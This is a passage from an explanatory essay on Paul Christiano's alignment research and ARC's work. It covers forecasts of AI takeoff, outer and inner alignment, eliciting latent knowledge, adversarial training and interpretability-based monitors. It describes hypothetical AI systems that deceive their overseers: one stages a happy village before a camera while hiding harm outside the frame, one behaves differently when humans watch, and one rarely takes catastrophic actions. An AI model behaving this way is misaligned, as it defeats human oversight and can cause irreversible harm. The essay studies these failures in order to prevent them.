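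They bet reputation, not money. Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability Christiano had, so he would gain one bit of credit if it happened. If it did not, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit.

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Yudkowsky had won, and Christiano confirmed it, according to a comment under the post. Both models failed on problem 6, which was the hardest by Christiano's rule, so neither achieved the result he had given a 4% chance.

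The result is weaker evidence about takeoff than the publicity around the bet might suggest. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than any it had solved. Christiano had warned that theorem proving had attracted little investment and had almost no trend to extrapolate, so a surprise there would be weak evidence about progress in a crowded and lucrative field.

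But he had also committed to changing his mind, writing that gold might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. The actual result, gold in only some of the years and without the hardest problem, would move him less far in the same direction. His forecast was too low by his own standard, even if the contest was a poor test of foom.

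### Signs of acceleration in 2026

In the exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano said people could watch for the point when AI makes humans and machines together twice as good at advancing AI, and the entire field moves twice as fast. Five years after the exchange, one company may be close to this milestone.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises a study of Anthropic that METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, conducted inside the company from August to October 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

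The size of the speed-up is highly uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models. The 1.4 figure is more relevant to Christiano's milestone, which concerned the whole field. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Christiano was right that the speed-up would happen inside a large and closely watched company, but outsiders can see less of it than his picture implied.

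OpenAI's figures show that AI agents help much more with some research tasks than with others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the main results of OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026. The company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks checking on training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for running models. Human and machine work remain complementary here, which the two-curve model leaves out. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had already cautioned that bottlenecks would probably keep overall progress behind the company's measures of coding and experiments.

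A gradual speed-up at large companies fits Christiano's account better than a leap by an unknown laboratory would. But it is only weak evidence against foom, because Yudkowsky also expected useful but limited systems to come first. The two views differ more sharply about what happens next. If Anthropic really has reached the point where AI doubles the pace of research, the next doubling would be about six months away by Christiano's arithmetic, and much sooner under foom.

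## Outer and inner alignment and ARC's research plan

Christiano expected AI systems to do most alignment research eventually, but he thought work done far in advance mattered a lot because people would struggle to expand the effort quickly once takeoff had begun. He told Filan he knew of no long-term roadmap for building increasingly capable systems that stay aligned. Existing plans dealt with near-term systems and relied on experience to supply the rest. At ARC he was looking for a method that would not depend on such experience.

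### Two steps of one kind of plan

Christiano uses the terms outer and inner alignment for the two steps of a plan. Outer alignment means finding an objective that captures what humans want "well enough to be getting on with". Inner alignment means making the trained system pursue that objective and no other, even in rare or new situations. In the warehouse, an objective based only on recorded delivery times is an outer failure, because tampering with the records improves the score. A network that wants paper clips, and delivers the goods only so that training will preserve it, is an inner failure even if the objective is perfect.

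Christiano did not think every system has an outer part and an inner part. He pictured the possible routes to alignment as a tree. Only one branch needs to succeed, but each has its own problems, which divide neatly into outer and inner on only some branches. He expected the techniques that eventually work not to follow this division. He saw outer alignment mostly as a good place to start.

In his own work, Christiano preferred to separate low-stakes from high-stakes settings. In a low-stakes setting, no single decision can do great harm, so a good objective is enough if developers constantly retrain the system on its latest results. The system may behave badly for a while when it meets something new, but those bad results enter the training data and its behaviour improves. In a high-stakes setting, one decision can do irreversible damage before any retraining happens. Christiano would study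 that case by assuming that people can recognise a catastrophic action and asking how to build a system that never takes one.

He liked this division because the assumption is about the world. Anyone can look at a proposed use of AI and ask whether mistakes there are reversible. A researcher who instead assumes that a system will adopt whatever objective its developers use is making an assumption about the algorithm, which Christiano compared to a "magical ingredient". The researcher then drifts towards designs that rely almost entirely on that ingredient.

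His example of a high-stakes failure is a system that works well except that, once in every quadrillion decisions, it decides to start killing all the humans. Suppose its developers test a billion decisions. The chance that they see even one lethal decision is

1 − (1 − 10⁻¹⁵)^(10⁹) ≈ 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million. Now take the world Christiano described, with 100 billion AI systems, and suppose that each makes 10,000 decisions a day. Together they make a quadrillion decisions a day, so the chance of at least one lethal decision on the first day is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. The system's average behaviour is superb throughout. Nor does the failure require an unfamiliar situation, since the lethal case may belong to the same range of situations as the tests and simply be too rare to turn up in them.

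### The village in front of the camera

Even when stakes are low, developers need an objective, and choosing one becomes difficult once humans cannot judge the work. Christiano had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples of a system's behaviour, a model learns to predict their judgements, and the system is trained to behave in ways the model predicts they will prefer. The method requires people who can tell which of two behaviours is better. They usually can for an email, but few could for two versions of an infrastructure bill.

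An AI system's actions are easier to judge in hindsight. Christiano imagined a system that writes to a friend on his behalf. He could rate the email when he reads it, after the friend replies, or after three years, when he can see what became of the friendship. But the longer he waits, the more room the system has to manipulate whatever he will base his rating on.

Filan's research group studied another approach, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do. The difficulty is separating people's values from their mistakes. A legislator who votes for a harmful bill may want the harm or may have misjudged the bill's effects, and Christiano said no data cleanly distinguishes the two. The result depends on the researcher's assumptions about how people err, and Christiano did not think anyone had good enough assumptions.

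The best method Christiano could describe starts from things that are easy to measure. Developers train a model to predict what a camera will record if a given plan is carried out. Humans watch the predicted video for each plan, and the AI system carries out the plan whose video they like best.

Now the system is searching for whatever produces the most attractive video. It could make the world better, or it could build a pleasant village and keep the camera pointed at it while everything outside the frame is terrible. The humans see happy people in the village and choose that plan. They would also tend to choose a future they can understand. If nine videos are incomprehensible and the tenth makes sense, they will pick the tenth, whether the AI has kept the world sane or only staged a scene that looks sane.

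The model's prediction in this example is correct because the camera will record a happy village, so more accurate prediction does not help. But a system that deliberately arranges the village must have information about what lies outside the frame in order to keep the camera from pointing at it. Christiano hoped to get at that information. He thought that revealing such a glaring difference between the world and the report was not much to ask of interpretability, the study of what a network computes internally.

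### Keeping the knowledge and discarding the aim

Christiano wanted to modify gradient descent to produce useful knowledge about the world without attaching it to a harmful aim. He illustrated this with a deliberately unrealistic system that starts with some facts, derives new ones by fixed rules, and then searches for an action that gets somebody to press its reward button. Developers could keep the facts and rules but replace the last step with one that answers questions. Humans would check the system's reasoning one step at a time, using the facts already established to judge each new one. They could then use its answers to score plans by how good the resulting world would be.

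This works only if humans can understand the facts. Suppose the model represents the world as atoms bouncing around, while humans care about cats and people. The model can easily find the plan that leaves the fewest atoms in a room, but it needs a translation from atoms to people to find the plan that makes people happy.

Developers could train a translator on labelled examples of cats, but two translators would fit the labels equally well. One reports whether there is a cat, and the other predicts whether a human would say there is a cat. They differ only where something would fool the human, and in those cases the human labels are wrong too. Optimising the second translator's answers would produce the village again.

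Christiano said that favouring the simpler or faster translator is not enough either. The honest translator may not be simpler, because a definition of "cat" in terms of atoms could be enormously long, while a model that predicts human speech already has much of what it needs to predict human beliefs. Consistency checks are also insufficient. A translator that reports barking should usually report a dog too, but people's beliefs are consistent in the same way, so a translator that predicts those beliefs could pass.

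ARC was trying to score why a model passes a check. For example, a model's reports of barking and of dogs might agree for a very simple reason, in an extreme case a single number in the network, or because of a complicated correlation in the inputs. Christiano wanted an objective that favored the simple explanation, but he admitted that none of the versions he had described quite worked.

### The reference manual and the search for rare failures

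Christiano's earlier work relied on breaking hard tasks into pieces that humans, helped by AI systems, could check. Both debate, in which AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge, and amplification, in which a human with AI assistants trains a series of stronger systems, depended on this. He had come to see a limit to this approach, because some facts, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, can't be found by dividing a question into smaller ones. Gradient descent puts many such facts into a network, and a human checking the network's work may have no access to them.

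Imitative generalization, a method Christiano had proposed in an earlier post, adds a reference manual. Gradient descent searches for a manual that helps humans make good predictions when they take everything in it as true. The humans then use the same manual for tasks they could not otherwise do. The manual stores the knowledge separately from any agent with aims of its own. But he thought text was far too limited. A billion-parameter simulation of atoms would need a manual with a billion numbers in it, and someone who read them all could say where the atoms are but not where the people are.

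Christiano favoured adversarial training for inner alignment. An adversary, human or machine, looks for inputs that make the system propose something catastrophic. Nobody gets hurt because the system is not connected to anything, and developers can reject the proposal and train against it. Because the worst inputs may be very hard to find, he would also let the adversary alter the network's internal activity directly, and use interpretability to see, for instance, whether the system checks if humans are watching. Such alterations can be hard to interpret, since almost any action is good in some situation and the altered activity may not correspond to a situation anyone can identify. Formal verification is the most extreme version of this approach, since it proves that no alteration within specified limits produces a bad action.

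Christiano suspected that a full solution to either outer or inner alignment would need the same separation of knowledge from aims. If a manual of facts is smaller than a scheming agent that contains the same facts, gradient descent might find the manual more easily. He said it was very unclear whether anyone could make this work, and he thought adversarial training or verification would probably still be needed.

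### The research loop and its critics

His daily work followed a loop. He invented a situation in which an AI system tries to kill everyone despite the best existing techniques, and reduced the story to the few conditions that make it end badly. Then he tried to design an algorithm for that case alone. If he succeeded, he could look for a single algorithm that covered all the cases so far, though he called this step mostly a formality at that stage. Usually he went back to the beginning and looked for a story that defeated the new algorithm.

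Christiano granted that many of these stories were unrealistic, and engineers who can test real models may find them too far-fetched to guide research. He used them because he hoped for a simple algorithm that never deliberately tries to kill its users, and such an algorithm ought to handle simple, artificial cases as well as likely ones. This is a good reason if the algorithm exists, but if it doesn't, a researcher could spend years on cases that no real system will present.

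Researchers at MIRI objected from the opposite direction. As Filan described their view, people do not yet understand basics such as what an agent is or how decisions should work, and should develop a theory of these before trying to solve alignment. Christiano preferred to work on an algorithm until he could see exactly where he needed a concept like optimisation. He would then know what the theory had to do, whereas somebody who simply wants to understand optimisation has no clear way to tell when they have finished. Even then, he would read what others had written and carry on with the algorithm. He did not think MIRI's approach was crazy, and accepted that it might suit sciences that begin by observing nature.

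Christiano and Yudkowsky also differed over what a solution has to achieve. Both thought that getting a very powerful AI to hand over a strawberry captured much of the problem. But Christiano wanted an aligned system to be as effective as any unaligned rival, since otherwise people would have a strong incentive to use the rival. Yudkowsky gave this much less weight. Christiano's standard is harder to meet because it rules out safe methods that waste most of a model's knowledge.

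### What came of the plan

ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge, which Christiano wrote with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, used the example of an AI guarding a diamond in a vault instead of the village example. It asked how to train the AI to say whether the diamond is still there when a thief has put a fake image in front of the camera. Like the interview, the report proposed training methods and then looked for cases in which they would fail, but it did not find a method that passed this test.

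ARC then turned to heuristic arguments, which resemble proofs but can be revised. In a heuristic argument, one assumes that two quantities are unrelated until somebody points out a connection. ARC hoped to use such arguments to explain why a model normally predicts a safe diamond. If the model one day predicted the same picture for a different reason, the explanation would no longer apply and humans would get a warning. Christiano had followed his own method and reached this theory by working on an algorithm, though he could not finish it. But ARC has spent years on the basic question of what counts as an explanation, which also lends some support to MIRI's point.

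ARC also started a team to test whether AI models had dangerous abilities. According to METR's *Paul Christiano*, this team was originally called ARC Evals and became METR, the evaluator that later studied research speed at Anthropic. In 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* describes his job as designing and running tests of frontier models, mainly for abilities that matter to national security.

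In 2025 ARC chose a narrower goal, which Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, connect to adversarial training. Let M be the model, x an input, and C a detector that outputs 1 for a catastrophic action and 0 for any other. An adversary adjusts the distribution of inputs D to increase

E[C(M(x))], with x drawn from D

which is the probability of catastrophe, while training adjusts M to reduce it. The obvious way to estimate this probability is to run the model on many random inputs. For the system that kills once in a quadrillion decisions, the estimate will almost certainly be zero, and training will have nothing to correct.

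ARC wants to calculate such averages from the network's internal structure instead. For example, suppose the input z to a single artificial neuron follows a standard bell curve, and the neuron outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Averaging the outputs for a hundred random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.06, while the formula requires no sampling. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that for any computation on random inputs, some method of this kind does at least as well as sampling.

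Winer (2026) explains in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* how this could lead to an aligned system. Researchers would watch a model during training, record the structure it acquires, use that structure to estimate how often it would fail catastrophically, and train it to lower the estimate. They would not need to see any catastrophic examples. This would address the quadrillion problem directly, but only if the detector can recognise a catastrophe, since a detector shown only the village would classify it as safe.

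The results so far cover much simpler networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports that ARC can estimate the average output of a wide, untrained network more accurately than sampling can, without running the network. Hilton compares this to part of the base case in a proof by induction and expects the inductive step, which covers training, to be much harder. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) opened the problem to the public with at least $100,000 in prizes, starting with networks of eight hidden layers, each 256 neurons wide.

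Even tiny trained networks are hard to understand. Hilton writes in *AlgZoo* (2026) that the largest model ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next largest on which ARC spent substantial effort has 432, and ARC did not manage to fully understand it.

*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 2026) reported on a stronger conjecture, that some such method always beats sampling by at least a small margin. Sampling's squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n samples, so its sum over all n is infinite. ARC had conjectured that a better method could always make the sum finite. It found methods that do so for several kinds of problem, but in a collaboration between OpenAI and ARC, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. The original principle, which requires only that a method match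 sampling, remains open.

### Interpretability and Christiano's position in 2026

Interpretability has advanced since 2021, but some leading teams have stopped trying to understand networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure its progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announces a similar change at Anthropic, towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

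One of Lindsey's urgent reasons is that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only their outputs and written reasoning may miss more problems. Another is that Anthropic needs to investigate real misconduct by AI systems, including cyberattacks on real targets and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that does this for Claude. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

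This is partly encouraging for Christiano's hopes. Investigators need only one large discrepancy between the world and the report to expose the village, and they can find it without understanding the whole network. But translating a model's activity into text raises the problem of the cats and atoms again, because somebody has to establish that the text is true where humans cannot check. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind writes, in a post quoted in *Whatever the Odds* (Henry 2026), that interpretability may demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". Christiano was looking for a method that would also justify confidence when investigators find nothing.

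AI systems have begun to do some alignment research themselves, as he expected. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known failures, such as deception, to reduce by further training. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But public benchmarks already existed for these failures, and Chen and colleagues describe eliciting latent knowledge as much harder to supervise. ARC's counterexample also came from an area where researchers can check the results, in this case a mathematical disproof.

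In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI's business, appointed Christiano to its board and its Safety and Security Committee. He also runs ARC. As a government adviser, he recuses himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He estimates a 4% chance of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control within a year and 15% within three years. He presents these numbers as subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model. If developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects people to permanently lose control of it. He wants developers to improve their safeguards, slow down where necessary and share evidence that outsiders can check.
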